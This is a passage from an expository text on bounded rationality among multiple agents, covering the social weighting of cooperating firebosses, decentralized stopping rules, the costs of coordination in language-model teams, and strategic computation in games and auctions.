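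A few selfish firebosses, however, improved a selfless society. When everyone is selfless, nobody asks for help, so a fireboss may fight a large fire with one bulldozer while others who would lend theirs have no fire to fight. A selfish fireboss does ask, which moves bulldozers to where the fires are. As the number of selfish firebosses grows, lenders become scarce and the benefit disappears.

The selfless firebosses failed because nobody found out where help was needed, not because their interests conflicted. Tad Hogg (1995) had similarly argued in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems* that limited information can create social dilemmas even among agents designed to serve a single overall goal.

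### Adjusting the weights and learning whom to ask

A fireboss with a fixed attitude can lose land while it works out how each option would affect five neighbours. In 2001 Hogg and Jennings added a controller that applies metareasoning to this problem. The controller uses the number of bulldozers, the weather, the danger of the fire, and the requests the fireboss has already made to set the social weight and decide which neighbours to consider asking and whose losses to include in the sum. If resources are plentiful, it can include everyone.

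Firebosses with the controller lost less land than selfish or balanced ones, whether they had one, two or three bulldozers. In some settings the improvement was almost 50 percent. The park as a whole also lost less land.

Hogg and Jennings next let firebosses learn from experience. Each fireboss estimates how much land a request to each neighbour will save, and after each request it moves that neighbour's estimate part of the way towards the result. With a learning rate of one half, for example, an estimate of 10 hectares rises to 15 after a loan that saves 20, and falls to 5 after a refusal. The fireboss favours the neighbours with the highest estimates but sometimes tries others.

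Learning reduced losses further at every level of resources. A faster learning rate helped most when each fireboss had only one bulldozer and therefore the least time to waste on refusals. Trying new neighbours mostly made things worse, partly because bulldozers from distant regions took longer to arrive. A single learner among selfish firebosses gained little because it could learn only to stop asking them for help.

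### How much did the experiments show?

The design of the experiments partly guaranteed the balanced firebosses' success. With equal weights, a fireboss's score is half the total utility of everyone in the sum, so it picks the action with the highest total. Hogg and Jennings judged the park by that same total, so balanced firebosses could hardly have done worse than those with other attitudes if estimates were perfect and took no time. Their individual results add little, because in a park of identical firebosses each can expect about a sixth of the total loss. The comparison does test whether equal weights keep their advantage when estimates are rough and take time, and in Phoenix they did.

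The controller provides better evidence that an agent's limits should affect how it treats others. A fireboss with perfect information and unlimited time could not reduce the park's losses by changing its weights or by ignoring some neighbours. Firebosses with the controller did both, and the park lost less land than under fixed equal weights. But the controller also changed which neighbours they asked, so we cannot tell from the experiment which change helped most. All these results come from one simulation with six agents.

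### Comparing and guessing utilities

Hogg and Jennings took the weighted sum from the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed it in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955). Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each individual's preferences and society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant.

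Suppose one plan saves 8 hectares for fireboss A and none for fireboss B, a second does the reverse, and a third saves 4 for each. If utility is proportional to land saved, a coin toss between the first two plans gives each fireboss the same expected utility as the third. Both are therefore indifferent between the two options, so society must be as well. This rules out any bonus for an equal result. Hogg and Jennings accept that social welfare functions of this kind can be unfair.

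The theorem does not determine the weights. If B multiplies all its utilities by ten, B's choices stay the same, but the 12 hectares that B stands to lose now count as 120 in A's sum. Equal weights therefore have no meaning until the agents' utilities share a unit. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each utility has a meaning of its own. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights, but needs a further condition.

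Limited agents will not satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions exactly. Small departures from unanimity do little harm, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the result is still close to a weighted sum. Differences in belief are more serious. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies Harsanyi's theorem to artificial agents, points out that the theorem fails when individuals use different subjective probabilities. A fireboss avoids this problem by using its own probabilities to estimate everyone's losses. But firebosses A and B may then score the same loan differently, because B may know of a danger in its region that A does not.

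*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* points out that the theorem's weights must be the same in every situation, so the theorem also seems to conflict with the controller, which changes its weights from fire to fire. The two are compatible if the changing weights are part of the fireboss's procedure and not its goal. If the goal is to lose as little land as possible across the park, its weights are always equal, but under time pressure a fireboss may serve that goal better by calculating with different ones.

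Hogg and Jennings deal with the problem of units by assuming that agents' utilities are comparable. This is reasonable in Phoenix, where every fireboss measures success in land lost. They concede that nobody has a comprehensive solution for software agents in general, but think designers can make workable assumptions.

Guessing is also easier in Phoenix than in most settings, because a fireboss can predict how fires spread and knows that its neighbours also want to save land. *Incorporating Helpful Behavior into Collaborative Planning* (Kamar, Gal and Grosz, 2009) covers a harder case, in which an agent must decide whether to help a partner whose plans it only partly knows, when helping uses resources and may not work. Under the paper's proposal, the helper assigns probabilities to what its partner believes about how to carry out the task.

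### Why would a self-interested agent follow the rule?

The formula gives a selfish agent no reason to adopt a social weight above zero. In a balanced society, a selfish fireboss can borrow from its neighbours without ever lending to them. Hogg and Jennings criticise game theory and decision theory for not explaining why an agent should take others into account, but their own rule does not explain it either.

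Learning whom to ask does little to discourage a fireboss from always refusing to lend, because it then receives fewer requests, which does it no harm. If its neighbours stopped counting its losses in their decisions, they would see no benefit in lending to it, and it would have a reason to lend. Hogg and Jennings suggest that agents could also use experience to decide whose interests to count, but the estimates their firebosses learned were about whom to ask.

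Hogg and Jennings' main reply is that they are advising designers, who want a system to perform well while leaving decisions to the individual agents. A designer who controls every agent can choose the weights. For mixed societies, Hogg and Jennings point out that balanced firebosses withstand selfish neighbours better than selfless firebosses do. But this does not show that a selfish fireboss would gain by becoming balanced.

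Other researchers appeal to self-interest. Glass and Grosz (2003) argue that agents weighing group commitments against outside offers can gain in the long term from choices that leave them worse off now, because those choices create a better society to live in. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, describe agents that adopt another's goal for their own advantage, as people do when they feed chickens to eat them later. Both reasons require the helper to benefit eventually, so neither gives an agent a reason to help a stranger it will never meet again.

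### Adopting goals instead of adding utilities

David and colleagues reject the principle of social rationality because it depends on utilities. Newell's principle mentions only goals and leaves open how the agent pursues them. They argue that joint benefit and joint loss bring the details of calculation back into a description meant to exclude them. They also think utility hides what agents really want, as when a company loses money on a newspaper for the sake of prestige.

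Neither objection is decisive. A utility function can include prestige, and an observer can judge an action by its joint benefit without requiring the agent to calculate that benefit. But judging actions this way does not help a designer whose agent has to find the right action.

David and colleagues propose five rules in place of the principle, each of which permits an action or the adoption of a goal. An agent may:

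- act for its own goals;
- adopt the goal of an agent it depends on;
- take an action that another agent believes will achieve the goal, even if it has doubts itself;
- adopt another's goal simply because it can help;
- do what another agent wants it to do.

An agent with spare resources should follow as many of these rules as it can. An agent without them should follow only the first three, which serve its own goals directly or through exchange.

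These rules also limit how much an agent does for others when resources are short. But David and colleagues assume for now that the agents' goals do not conflict. A and B both aim to save their land, and these goals conflict when both regions need the same bulldozer at once. To choose between them, a fireboss needs to know how much land each stands to lose, which the utilities were meant to show.

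### Deciding whom to consider

Like a solitary agent, a social agent has to decide how long to think and about what. It must also decide whose interests to think about, and Hogg and Jennings leave open how it should choose.

The value of computation gives a partial answer. Suppose the balanced fireboss in region A knows only that the risk of fire in each neighbour's region is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.2. It therefore expects either neighbour to lose 9 hectares by making a loan. The expected net saving for the park is 14 − 9 = 5 hectares if it asks B and 11 − 9 = 2 hectares if it asks C.

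Finding out only B's risk does not help A. If the risk is low, A still asks B, and if it is high, asking either B or C saves 2 hectares. Finding out only C's risk does not help either, because even a low risk only makes C as good as B. If A finds out both, it can switch to C when B's risk is high and C's is low. This happens one time in four and saves an extra 3 hectares, so finding out both risks saves 0.75 hectares on average. If more land than that would burn while A estimates the risks, it should ask B immediately.

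A selfish fireboss would ask B regardless of the risks, so it has no reason to estimate them. How much an agent should think about others therefore depends on how much weight it gives their interests. If a controller lowers the social weight, finding out whom the fireboss's actions would harm also becomes less valuable.

A fireboss that leaves a neighbour out of the sum ignores any harm to that neighbour. Under the original figures, a balanced fireboss that left B out would score asking B at 7 and asking C at 2.5. It would ask B, and the park would be 3 hectares worse off than if it had asked C. A fireboss with no time to estimate B's risk can avoid this bias by using a typical figure for the risk or by not considering B as a lender.

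## When should cooperating agents stop thinking and act?

A fireboss has to weigh its own land against its neighbours' because two regions may need the same bulldozer. When several agents share one utility function, they agree about every outcome and none can gain by misleading another. A single agent can compute until the expected improvement no longer justifies continuing. A group can't easily apply this rule, even with a shared utility function, because each member sees only its own progress and the best time to stop depends on everyone's.

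### One stop ends the work for all

The computer scientists Carlin and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Monitoring of Distributed Anytime Algorithms*, call this the decentralized monitoring problem. Each agent runs an anytime algorithm on one part of a larger task. Two rovers, for example, might each plan how to sample rocks. The work proceeds in steps, up to a deadline:

1. Every agent knows the starting quality of every part and the performance profile of every algorithm. One agent's progress does not affect another's.
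2. At each step, an agent may pay to check the quality of its own part. It may instead pay for a check that shows all the agents the quality of every part. Neither check uses up a step.
3. Each agent then continues or stops.
4. If all of them continue, each part moves to a new quality, with the probabilities in its performance profile. An agent doesn't see the new quality unless it checks.
5. If any agent stops, all work ends. The group's utility depends on the quality of all the parts and the time used, less the cost of the checks.

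Each agent therefore has to decide whether to stop or continue without knowing how good the other parts are. Whatever it decides, another agent may end the work.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Two agents have one decision left, whether to stop or continue for one more step. Each agent's part is equally likely to be of low or high quality, and each agent can see the quality of its own part without effort. Stopping is worth 0, and the table shows what the group gains if both continue.

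| | Agent 2's part is low | Agent 2's part is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's part is low** | 4 | −5 |
| **Agent 1's part is high** | −5 | 1 |

The simplest method, which Carlin and Zilberstein call greedy, treats the other agent as part of the environment and assumes that the other agent always continues. An agent with a low part then expects 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5 = −0.5 from continuing, and an agent with a high part expects −0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = −2. Both agents therefore always stop, and the group gets 0.

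Suppose instead that each agent continues only when its own part is low. The work then goes on only if both parts are low, which happens one time in four, so the group expects to gain 4 × 1/4 = 1. An agent with a low part can afford to continue because the other agent will stop the work if its part is high. The greedy agents overlook this protection. (Carlin and Zilberstein's own illustration uses a different table, and their arithmetic works only if the agents carry on whenever either of them wants to. Under their stated rule, the greedy agents in that table would find the best joint policy.)

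Neither agent can correct the mistake alone. If one agent always stops, nothing the other does matters, so "always stop" for both is a Nash equilibrium. "Continue only when low" is another, and "continue only when high" is a third, worth 0.25. As in the matching game, a shared goal does not determine which equilibrium to play. Carlin and Zilberstein avoid the problem by computing both policies together in advance and giving each agent its own.

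### What is a check worth?

Now suppose that checking even its own part reduces an agent's payoff. If neither agent checks, they should stop, because continuing has an expected value of −1.25. If only agent 1 checks, they should still stop, because continuing has an expected value of −0.5 even when agent 1 finds a low result. But if both check, they can follow the better policy and gain 1. Each check is therefore worthless without the other, and making both is worthwhile if each reduces the payoff by less than 0.5. A single agent could run both checks itself, but here each agent has to rely on the other to do its share.

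Agents that know the quality of both parts do better still. They continue when the parts are both low or both high, for an expected gain of 1.25. Sharing this information every time therefore adds only 0.25 to the expected gain from looking at their own parts alone. They can make fewer shared checks if they agree that agent 1 will call for one only when its own part is high. If agent 1 doesn't call, agent 2 can infer that agent 1's part is low. This halves the number of shared checks, so each is worth up to 0.5.

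### How hard is it to find the best policy?

If one agent makes all the decisions, it can find its stopping policy by dynamic programming. It starts at the deadline, when it must stop, and works backwards, comparing the value of stopping with the value of continuing at each time and quality level. The work grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *Decision-Theoretic Meta-reasoning in Partially Observable and Decentralized Settings* (Carlin, 2012) shows that this remains true when several algorithms run at once, provided that only one agent decides when to stop or that every agent can see all the progress without spending time or resources on monitoring.

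The problem becomes NP-complete when two or more agents decide based on private information, even if there are only two and each can check its own part for free, as in the example. Working backwards no longer suffices, because agent 1's right choice at each quality level depends on what agent 2 would do at each of its own levels, and vice versa. Carlin and Zilberstein prove that the problem is hard by showing that any method for solving it would also solve a known NP-complete problem, in which two sensors receive different signals and must make decisions that fit together.

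Decentralized control in general is harder. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues analysed it in *The complexity of decentralized control of Markov decision processes* (2002), and Carlin classes it as NEXP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can verify in exponential time. Researchers have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve NEXP-hard problems, but they have not proved this for NP-complete ones.

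In the general problem, one agent's actions can affect what the others observe, so an agent's best action may depend on everything it has seen. With two possible observations at each step, an agent planning five steps must choose an action for each of 31 possible histories. If it has two actions to choose from, that agent alone has more than two billion possible policies. By contrast, a monitoring agent needs to remember only the last quality it saw, when it saw it, and the current time. With five quality levels and six steps, these form at most 180 combinations.

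### Rovers and maximum flow

Carlin and Zilberstein tried their method on two problems. In the first, two rovers plan how to sample rocks whose locations they learn only after they arrive. Carlin and Zilberstein ran the planning algorithm 10,000 times on random cases to obtain its performance profile, which had five quality levels and six time steps. In the second, two suppliers each calculate the largest flow of goods that a network can carry to a customer. The profile for this problem had ten quality levels and ten time steps. The table shows how long it took to compute the agents' joint policies.

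| Problem | What an agent can check | Seconds to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Rover planning | Its own progress | 2.8 |
| Rover planning | Everyone's progress | 129 |
| Maximum flow | Its own progress | 11.4 |
| Maximum flow | Everyone's progress | 370 |

Before the agents start, a designer can work out when they should stop planning. If the rovers had to work this out themselves, they might spend two minutes on it and lose more time than they saved.

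The greedy method requires much less computation and often does as well as the coordinated one. Carlin compared the two on the rover problem under nine different penalties for time. They scored the same under eight, and under the ninth the greedy rovers scored 0.22 and the coordinated ones 0.30. Coordination matters only at intermediate penalties, because everyone should continue when the penalty is low and stop when it is high. The greedy rovers also gave up checking their progress sooner as the penalty for checking increased.

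Greedy agents did worse when one part of the task mattered more than the other. In one version of the flow problem, agent 1's part counted for 10 percent of the result and agent 2's for 90 percent. Under the coordinated policy, agent 1 mostly left the decision to agent 2. The greedy agent 1 stopped after one step without checking anything, which ended agent 2's work as well. It had little reason to check, since its own progress was a very poor indicator of the overall result.

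Zilberstein and Carlin recommend in *Bounded Rationality in Multiagent Systems Using Decentralized Metareasoning* that the agent with the critical task decide when to stop. Appointing one decision-maker also makes the computation polynomial again. This is useful for larger groups, because only their greedy method worked well with more than two agents.

### Deciding whether to coordinate

Carlin and Zilberstein's agents start with fixed tasks. In *Towards Bounded-Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raja and Lesser (2001) consider cooperating agents that keep receiving new tasks, some of which depend on other agents' work. Such an agent has to decide how much to deliberate about each task and how much to discuss it. Their example is an office agent that answers the telephone and pays bills. It should take less time to decide whether to answer the phone than to sort the bills, because the caller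 may hang up.

Raja and Lesser propose giving each agent a meta-level controller, a component that makes quick decisions about slower ones. It decides whether to accept, delay or reject a new task, how much effort to put into scheduling, and how much spare time to leave for surprises. It also decides whether to negotiate with another agent about when each will finish its work, and whether to try again if the negotiation fails. Negotiating over several rounds is more likely to produce a good agreement than a single round, but it delays every task that depends on the outcome, so the controller takes into account the time spent negotiating as well as the time spent thinking.

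Raja and Lesser propose learning the controller's policy in advance so that the controller takes little computation to run. They would use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, to learn a separate policy for each kind of environment. Their paper is a research proposal, so it argues that agents should account for the resources coordination uses but does not establish how much an agent would gain by doing so.

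### When is a team better than one agent?

Recent experiments with language models measure the overhead of coordination. Engineers can give a task to one agent or divide it among several. Under a fixed computation budget, each additional agent leaves less for the others. The budget is usually set in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a single agent should do at least as well as a team if it uses its information perfectly. A message summarising information can lose some of what is relevant to the answer but cannot add to it. An agent with all the information could write itself the same message and answer from that, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

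They tested this on questions that require several facts in succession, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same number of reasoning tokens. With only 100 tokens, the single agent answered 29 percent correctly on average, compared with 37 percent for a team whose members debated. With 500 tokens, the single agent answered 39 percent correctly and the debaters 38 percent. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best.

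The theoretical argument covers only what information is available and leaves out the work of using it. A summary gives an ideal reasoner no new information, but it can make the answer easier for a limited reasoner to find. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that language models often use long texts poorly, and that a team of agents may do better than a single agent in those cases.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) turns this into a trade-off one can calculate. An agent makes more mistakes as the text it has to consider grows. Handing the work to a fresh agent removes that burden but may lose something important. The paper's example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Under the paper's assumed figures, a fresh agent fails on about 1 percent of transactions, but its failure rate rises to 5 percent by the 22nd transaction and 19 percent by the 100th. Each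 handoff has about a 2 percent chance of spoiling the result.

With six transactions, a single agent has a 92 percent chance of getting them all right. A team that brings in a fresh agent after every five has a 91 percent chance, so the handoff isn't worthwhile. With 20 transactions, the single agent's chance falls to 57 percent, while the team's falls only to 71 percent.

Anchan and Sen then measured both costs for a real model on a ledger task and predicted that the team would do better beyond ten transactions. The team did better at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 transactions), and its success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They tested only one model on one task, with no fewer than 20 transactions, so the results support the trade-off but don't confirm that the team's advantage begins at ten.

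### What coordination costs

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison. It tested single agents and four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and equal budgets. In an independent team, the members work separately and the system joins up their answers. Members of a decentralized team debate with one another, members of a centralized team report to a coordinator, and members of a hybrid team do both.

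| Organisation | Average success | Rounds of reasoning per task | Extra rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | – |
| Independent team | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% |
| Decentralized team | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% |
| Centralized team | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% |
| Hybrid team | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, centralized teams scored 80.8 percent higher than single agents. One member could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the material and craft the object in three steps. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

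Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of a set of tasks, because there is less room to improve and coordination takes as much effort as before. This threshold is at best a rough guide. Single agents succeeded on 62.9 percent of a set of office tasks, yet decentralized teams improved on that by 5.6 percent. Single agents succeeded on only 34.4 percent of command-line tasks, yet centralized teams did 19.2 percent worse. The effect used to calculate the threshold is also no longer statistically significant once they account for having only six sets of tasks. The models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or earlier, and as single agents improve, fewer tasks will fall below any fixed threshold.

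A comparison at equal budgets also leaves out the main advantage of dividing work, which is that it can finish sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, timed teams of one to five agents on programming projects. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a formula for the greatest possible gain in speed from using several processors. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, then:

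greatest speed-up with n agents = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Five agents can therefore work at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90 percent of the project can be done in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast if 20 percent can. In the experiments, teams gained most on the highly parallel projects and almost nothing on the highly serial ones. Even on the parallel projects, the teams overall fell significantly short of the limit, although Mieczkowski and colleagues had assigned the work in advance to keep coordination simple.

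Whether such a gain is worth having depends on how valuable time is relative to computation. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents on web-development tasks from 1 to 32. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, which they describe as the efficient size, but total tokens kept rising as they added agents. Users pay for the total, so a team of eight is worth the extra cost only if it finishes sooner or does better work, which tokens per agent don't measure.

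### When should a team of language models stop?

Engineers often fix the number of rounds of discussion in advance, which wastes computation on easy questions and may cut off hard ones. *ECMR* (2026) points out that stopping once the agents agree is also unreliable if they share a model, sources or tools, because they may all have made the same mistake. The paper proposes a controller that estimates what remains unresolved and chooses the next operation, such as an independent check. The controller stops the discussion when the expected gain in reliability no longer justifies the resources needed to continue. This is again a value-of-computation rule, but one controller applies it for the whole team.

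*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) has a stricter rule for agents that debate multiple-choice questions. After each round, the system averages the agents' probabilities for each answer and uses data from earlier cases to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the leading answer is right. The team acts only when that bound is high enough. This rule is meant to keep the probability of acting on a wrong answer below a chosen limit, even if the team uses all its permitted rounds without giving an answer.

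Both designs put the decision to stop in a separate mechanism. Carlin and Zilberstein's approach requires more of the individual agents, because a check is useful only if its result can change what the agent does next. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents searching for evidence rarely meet this condition, and often keep searching after judging their results useless. Agents told their budget tended to stop at the deadline rather than when the evidence warranted it. Permission to answer without evidence made one model stop earlier, but regardless of what it had found. Even putting a running count of useless results in the prompt did not make the agents use that count to decide when to stop. Most of these tests used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish how well the largest models would follow a stopping rule.

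## Can more thinking leave an agent worse off?

A coherent agent on its own never expects a free computation to harm it, because it can always ignore the result. This can fail when there are other agents, because they may change their behaviour once they know or suspect that the agent has done the computation, and ignoring the result won't reverse their reaction. The agents in what follows are rational in the strategic sense, so each pursues only its own payoff.

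### A guessing game

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two agents guess the colour of a card. The game works equally well with a fact that is hard to compute, such as whether the billionth decimal digit of pi is odd or even. Agent 1 guesses aloud, and then agent 2 guesses. If their guesses match, each gets 2 dollars, right or wrong. If their guesses differ, the agent who is right gets 6 dollars and the other gets nothing.

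Suppose neither agent has computed the digit. Agent 2 can copy agent 1 and get 2 dollars, or contradict agent 1 for an even chance of 6 dollars, which has an expected value of 3 dollars. It therefore contradicts, and each agent expects 3 dollars.

Now suppose that agent 1 computes the digit at no cost, and that agent 2 knows this. Agent 1 does best to give the right answer, because it gets 2 dollars whatever it guesses if agent 2 copies, and gets paid only for being right if agent 2 contradicts. Agent 2 can work this out and copies, so each agent gets 2 dollars. Agent 1 has lost a dollar by doing a free computation. Guessing at random, as it would have done before, wouldn't help, because agent 2 has no reason to expect that and would copy anyway.

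The table shows what the agents expect when each knows whether the other has computed the digit. Agent 1's payoff comes first.

| | Agent 2 hasn't computed | Agent 2 has computed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hasn't computed** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Agent 1 has computed** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Suppose computing is free, and each agent decides whether to compute and then sees what the other decided. If agent 1 doesn't compute, agent 2 gets 4 dollars by computing instead of 3. Agent 1 then gets 1 dollar, when it would have got 2 by computing too. In every equilibrium agent 1 computes and each agent gets 2 dollars, although they would have had 3 each without a computer. Two logically omniscient agents would also get only 2 each, since they would know the digit without computing it. Two limited agents can therefore do better in this game than two perfect reasoners. Memory limits can similarly help agents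 by making cooperation stable in repeated games.

### The harm comes from what others know

If agent 1 computes the digit in secret and agent 2 believes agent 1 hasn't, agent 2 still contradicts, and agent 1 collects 6 dollars. Secret computation cannot hurt an agent as long as the others' behaviour stays fixed, because the others are then part of the environment and the single-agent guarantee applies.

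However, agent 1 can be worse off merely because agent 2 suspects that it has computed the digit. Let p be the probability agent 2 assigns to this, and suppose that agent 1 guesses at random if it hasn't computed the digit. Agent 1's guess is then right with probability (1 + p)/2, so agent 2 expects 3(1 − p) dollars from contradicting it. Copying earns agent 2 2 dollars, which is more whenever p is above one third. In that case agent 2 copies, and agent 1 gets only 2 dollars even if it has computed nothing.

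An agent may therefore benefit if others know that it finds thinking expensive. Suppose agent 2 can't see whether agent 1 has computed the digit, but both know that doing so costs agent 1 c dollars. If c is zero, agent 2 always copies in equilibrium, because agent 1 would compute if there were any chance of a contradiction. If c is between 0 and 3, there is an equilibrium in which agent 1 computes one time in three and agent 2 contradicts with probability c/3. Agent 1 then expects 2 + c/3 dollars after paying for any computation, which is 2.50 dollars when c is 1.50. When c reaches 3, agent 1 never computes and expects the full 3 dollars.

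Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to comparing a player's payoff in a game where it has the information with its payoff in a different game where it doesn't. Neyman puts both situations in a single larger game and proves that a player cannot be worse off at equilibrium if only its own information improves. In the guessing game, open computation also changes agent 2's information, because agent 2 learns that agent 1 knows the digit. The case of suspicion fits Neyman's result. When p is below one third, agent 1 gets 6 dollars if it has computed and expects 3 if it hasn't, and when p is above one third, it gets 2 either way.

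Neyman's theorem shows where the harm comes from, but an agent can still be harmed if its rivals see it buying a faster computer. Liu similarly finds in *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* that players may give free information a negative value, and that relaxing the common-knowledge assumption can make its value non-negative again.

### When is more information safe?

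Whether more information can hurt an agent also depends on the agents' goals. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. A player's equilibrium payoff in such a game is the most it can guarantee itself against any opponent, and it can keep that guarantee by ignoring the new information. More information also cannot hurt agents that share one utility function and play their best joint policy, since they can ignore it together.

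More thinking can leave an agent worse off between these extremes, when the agents' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. *Positive value of information in games* identifies another class of games in which extra information is safe. In these games, once the players have the extra information, one combination of payoffs is the best possible for every player at once. That combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. The guessing game has no such combination, because each agent does best when it alone is right.

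An outsider can exploit this. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven". This is someone outside a game who knows something relevant to the players and can manipulate them by choosing what to reveal. In the guessing game, a maven could threaten to tell agent 1 the digit in front of agent 2, and each agent would pay up to a dollar to prevent it.

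### Making computation part of the strategy

The agents in the guessing game decide only whether to compute one fact. Bidders in an auction may also have to decide how long to compute and whose problem to work on. Suppose delivery companies are bidding for a contract. The contract's value to a company depends on how well the new deliveries fit its existing routes, and calculating this is a hard routing problem. The company can work on its own problem, but also on a rival's, to find out how strong the competition is.

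Larson and Sandholm's *Costly Valuation Computation in Auctions* treats these computations as moves in the game. Each bidder has anytime algorithms, with performance profiles, for its own valuation problem and its rivals'. A bidder's strategy specifies what it does at each step, given everything it has computed and every bid it has seen. It can compute for one more step on any bidder's problem or do nothing, and it can also bid when the rules allow. A deliberation equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in these strategies, so no bidder can gain by changing how it computes, how it bids, or both.

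Larson and Sandholm distinguish two ways a bidder can take a rival's valuation into account. In strong strategic computation, which they later call strategic deliberation, the bidder uses some of its own computation to work on the rival's problem. In weak strategic computation, it only consults the rival's performance profile and adapts its strategy to what the rival is likely to find. They consider the strong form worse because it takes resources away from the bidder's own problem.

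The theory assumes that every bidder knows all the performance profiles and costs of computing, and that finding the equilibrium takes no effort. It therefore has the same gap as type II rationality: it counts the computation used to value the contract but not the computation used to decide how to value it. It also leaves open how deeply a bidder with limited computing power can model its rivals.

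### What happens to honest bidding?

In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows its own valuation should bid exactly that amount, whatever the others do. Its bid determines whether it wins but not the price it pays, so bidding less can only make it miss a profitable purchase, and bidding more can only make it buy the item at a loss. Game theorists call such a strategy dominant, and a bidder who has one doesn't need to think about its rivals.

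This changes when bidders must pay to compute their valuations. Thompson and Leyton-Brown's *Valuation Uncertainty and Imperfect Introspection in Second-Price Auctions* gives an example with two bidders. The paper's figures are multiplied by 100 here. The item is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100 to each bidder, independently of its worth to the other. A bidder can pay 10 to find out its own valuation, or bid the average valuation, 50. The table shows the expected payoffs, with bidder A's first.

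| | B computes | B doesn't compute |
|---|---|---|
| **A computes** | 15, 15 | 15, 25 |
| **A doesn't compute** | 25, 15 | 0, 0 |

If B computes, A should not pay to compute, because it can bid 50 and win the item for free whenever B finds that it is worthless to B. If B doesn't compute, A should. A's best choice depends on B's, so A has no dominant strategy for deliberating.

Once a bidder has finished deliberating, it should still bid honestly, at its expected valuation, provided that it is risk-neutral and its rivals' information doesn't affect its own valuation. But computing a valuation and then bidding it is no longer a dominant strategy, because the right amount of computation depends on what the rivals do.

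The game has an equilibrium in which only A computes and another in which only B does. In a third, each computes with probability 0.6 and has an expected payoff of 15. All else being equal, a bidder would rather be the one that doesn't compute. If A's computer broke down and B knew it, B would compute and A would get 25. As in the guessing game, an agent can gain when others know it can't think.

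Adding more bidders doesn't produce much more thinking. At the same price of 10, Thompson and Leyton-Brown's formula implies that only two bidders compute in any equilibrium without randomization, even if dozens take part. A third would expect to gain only 6.25 from knowing its valuation, less than the 10 it would pay to learn it.

### When does it pay to compute a rival's valuation?

Thompson and Leyton-Brown's bidders can investigate only their own valuations. The next example adapts an auction from Larson and Sandholm's *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, in which a bidder can also investigate its rival's valuation. The figures are invented.

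An established company and a newcomer bid for a delivery contract in a Vickrey auction. The contract is equally likely to be worth 60 or 10 to the established company, which always computes its valuation because doing so costs almost nothing. The contract is equally likely to be worth 30 or 5 to the newcomer, which must spend 4 to compute its valuation. Without that computation, the newcomer has no workable routes, so the contract is worth nothing to it. The newcomer can also spend 1 to compute the established company's valuation.

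The newcomer can win only if its own valuation is 30 and its rival's is 10, which happens one time in four. It then pays 10 and gains 20. It has three sensible plans:

- If it computes nothing, it gets 0.
- If it computes only its own valuation, it expects 20 × 1/4 − 4 = 1.
- If it computes its rival's valuation first, it gives up when the answer is 60. When the answer is 10, it computes its own valuation and expects 20 × 1/2 − 4 = 6. The whole plan is therefore worth 6 × 1/2 − 1 = 2.

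The newcomer should look at its rival's problem first, even though nothing it finds there can change what the contract is worth to it. The look costs 1 and has an even chance of saving it 4. In general, if a rival's valuation is unbeatable with probability p, looking first is better than going straight to one's own problem when p times the cost of one's own computation is more than the cost of the look. (The range of costs that Larson and Sandholm give for this case doesn't follow from their payoffs.)

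Whether such behaviour can occur in equilibrium depends on the rules of the auction and on what limits the bidders. Larson and Sandholm compare bidders who pay for every step of computation with bidders who compute for free until a deadline:

| Auction for one item | Rules | Strategic computation with a deadline? | Strategic computation with a price per step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey | Sealed bids; the winner pays the second-highest bid | No | Yes |
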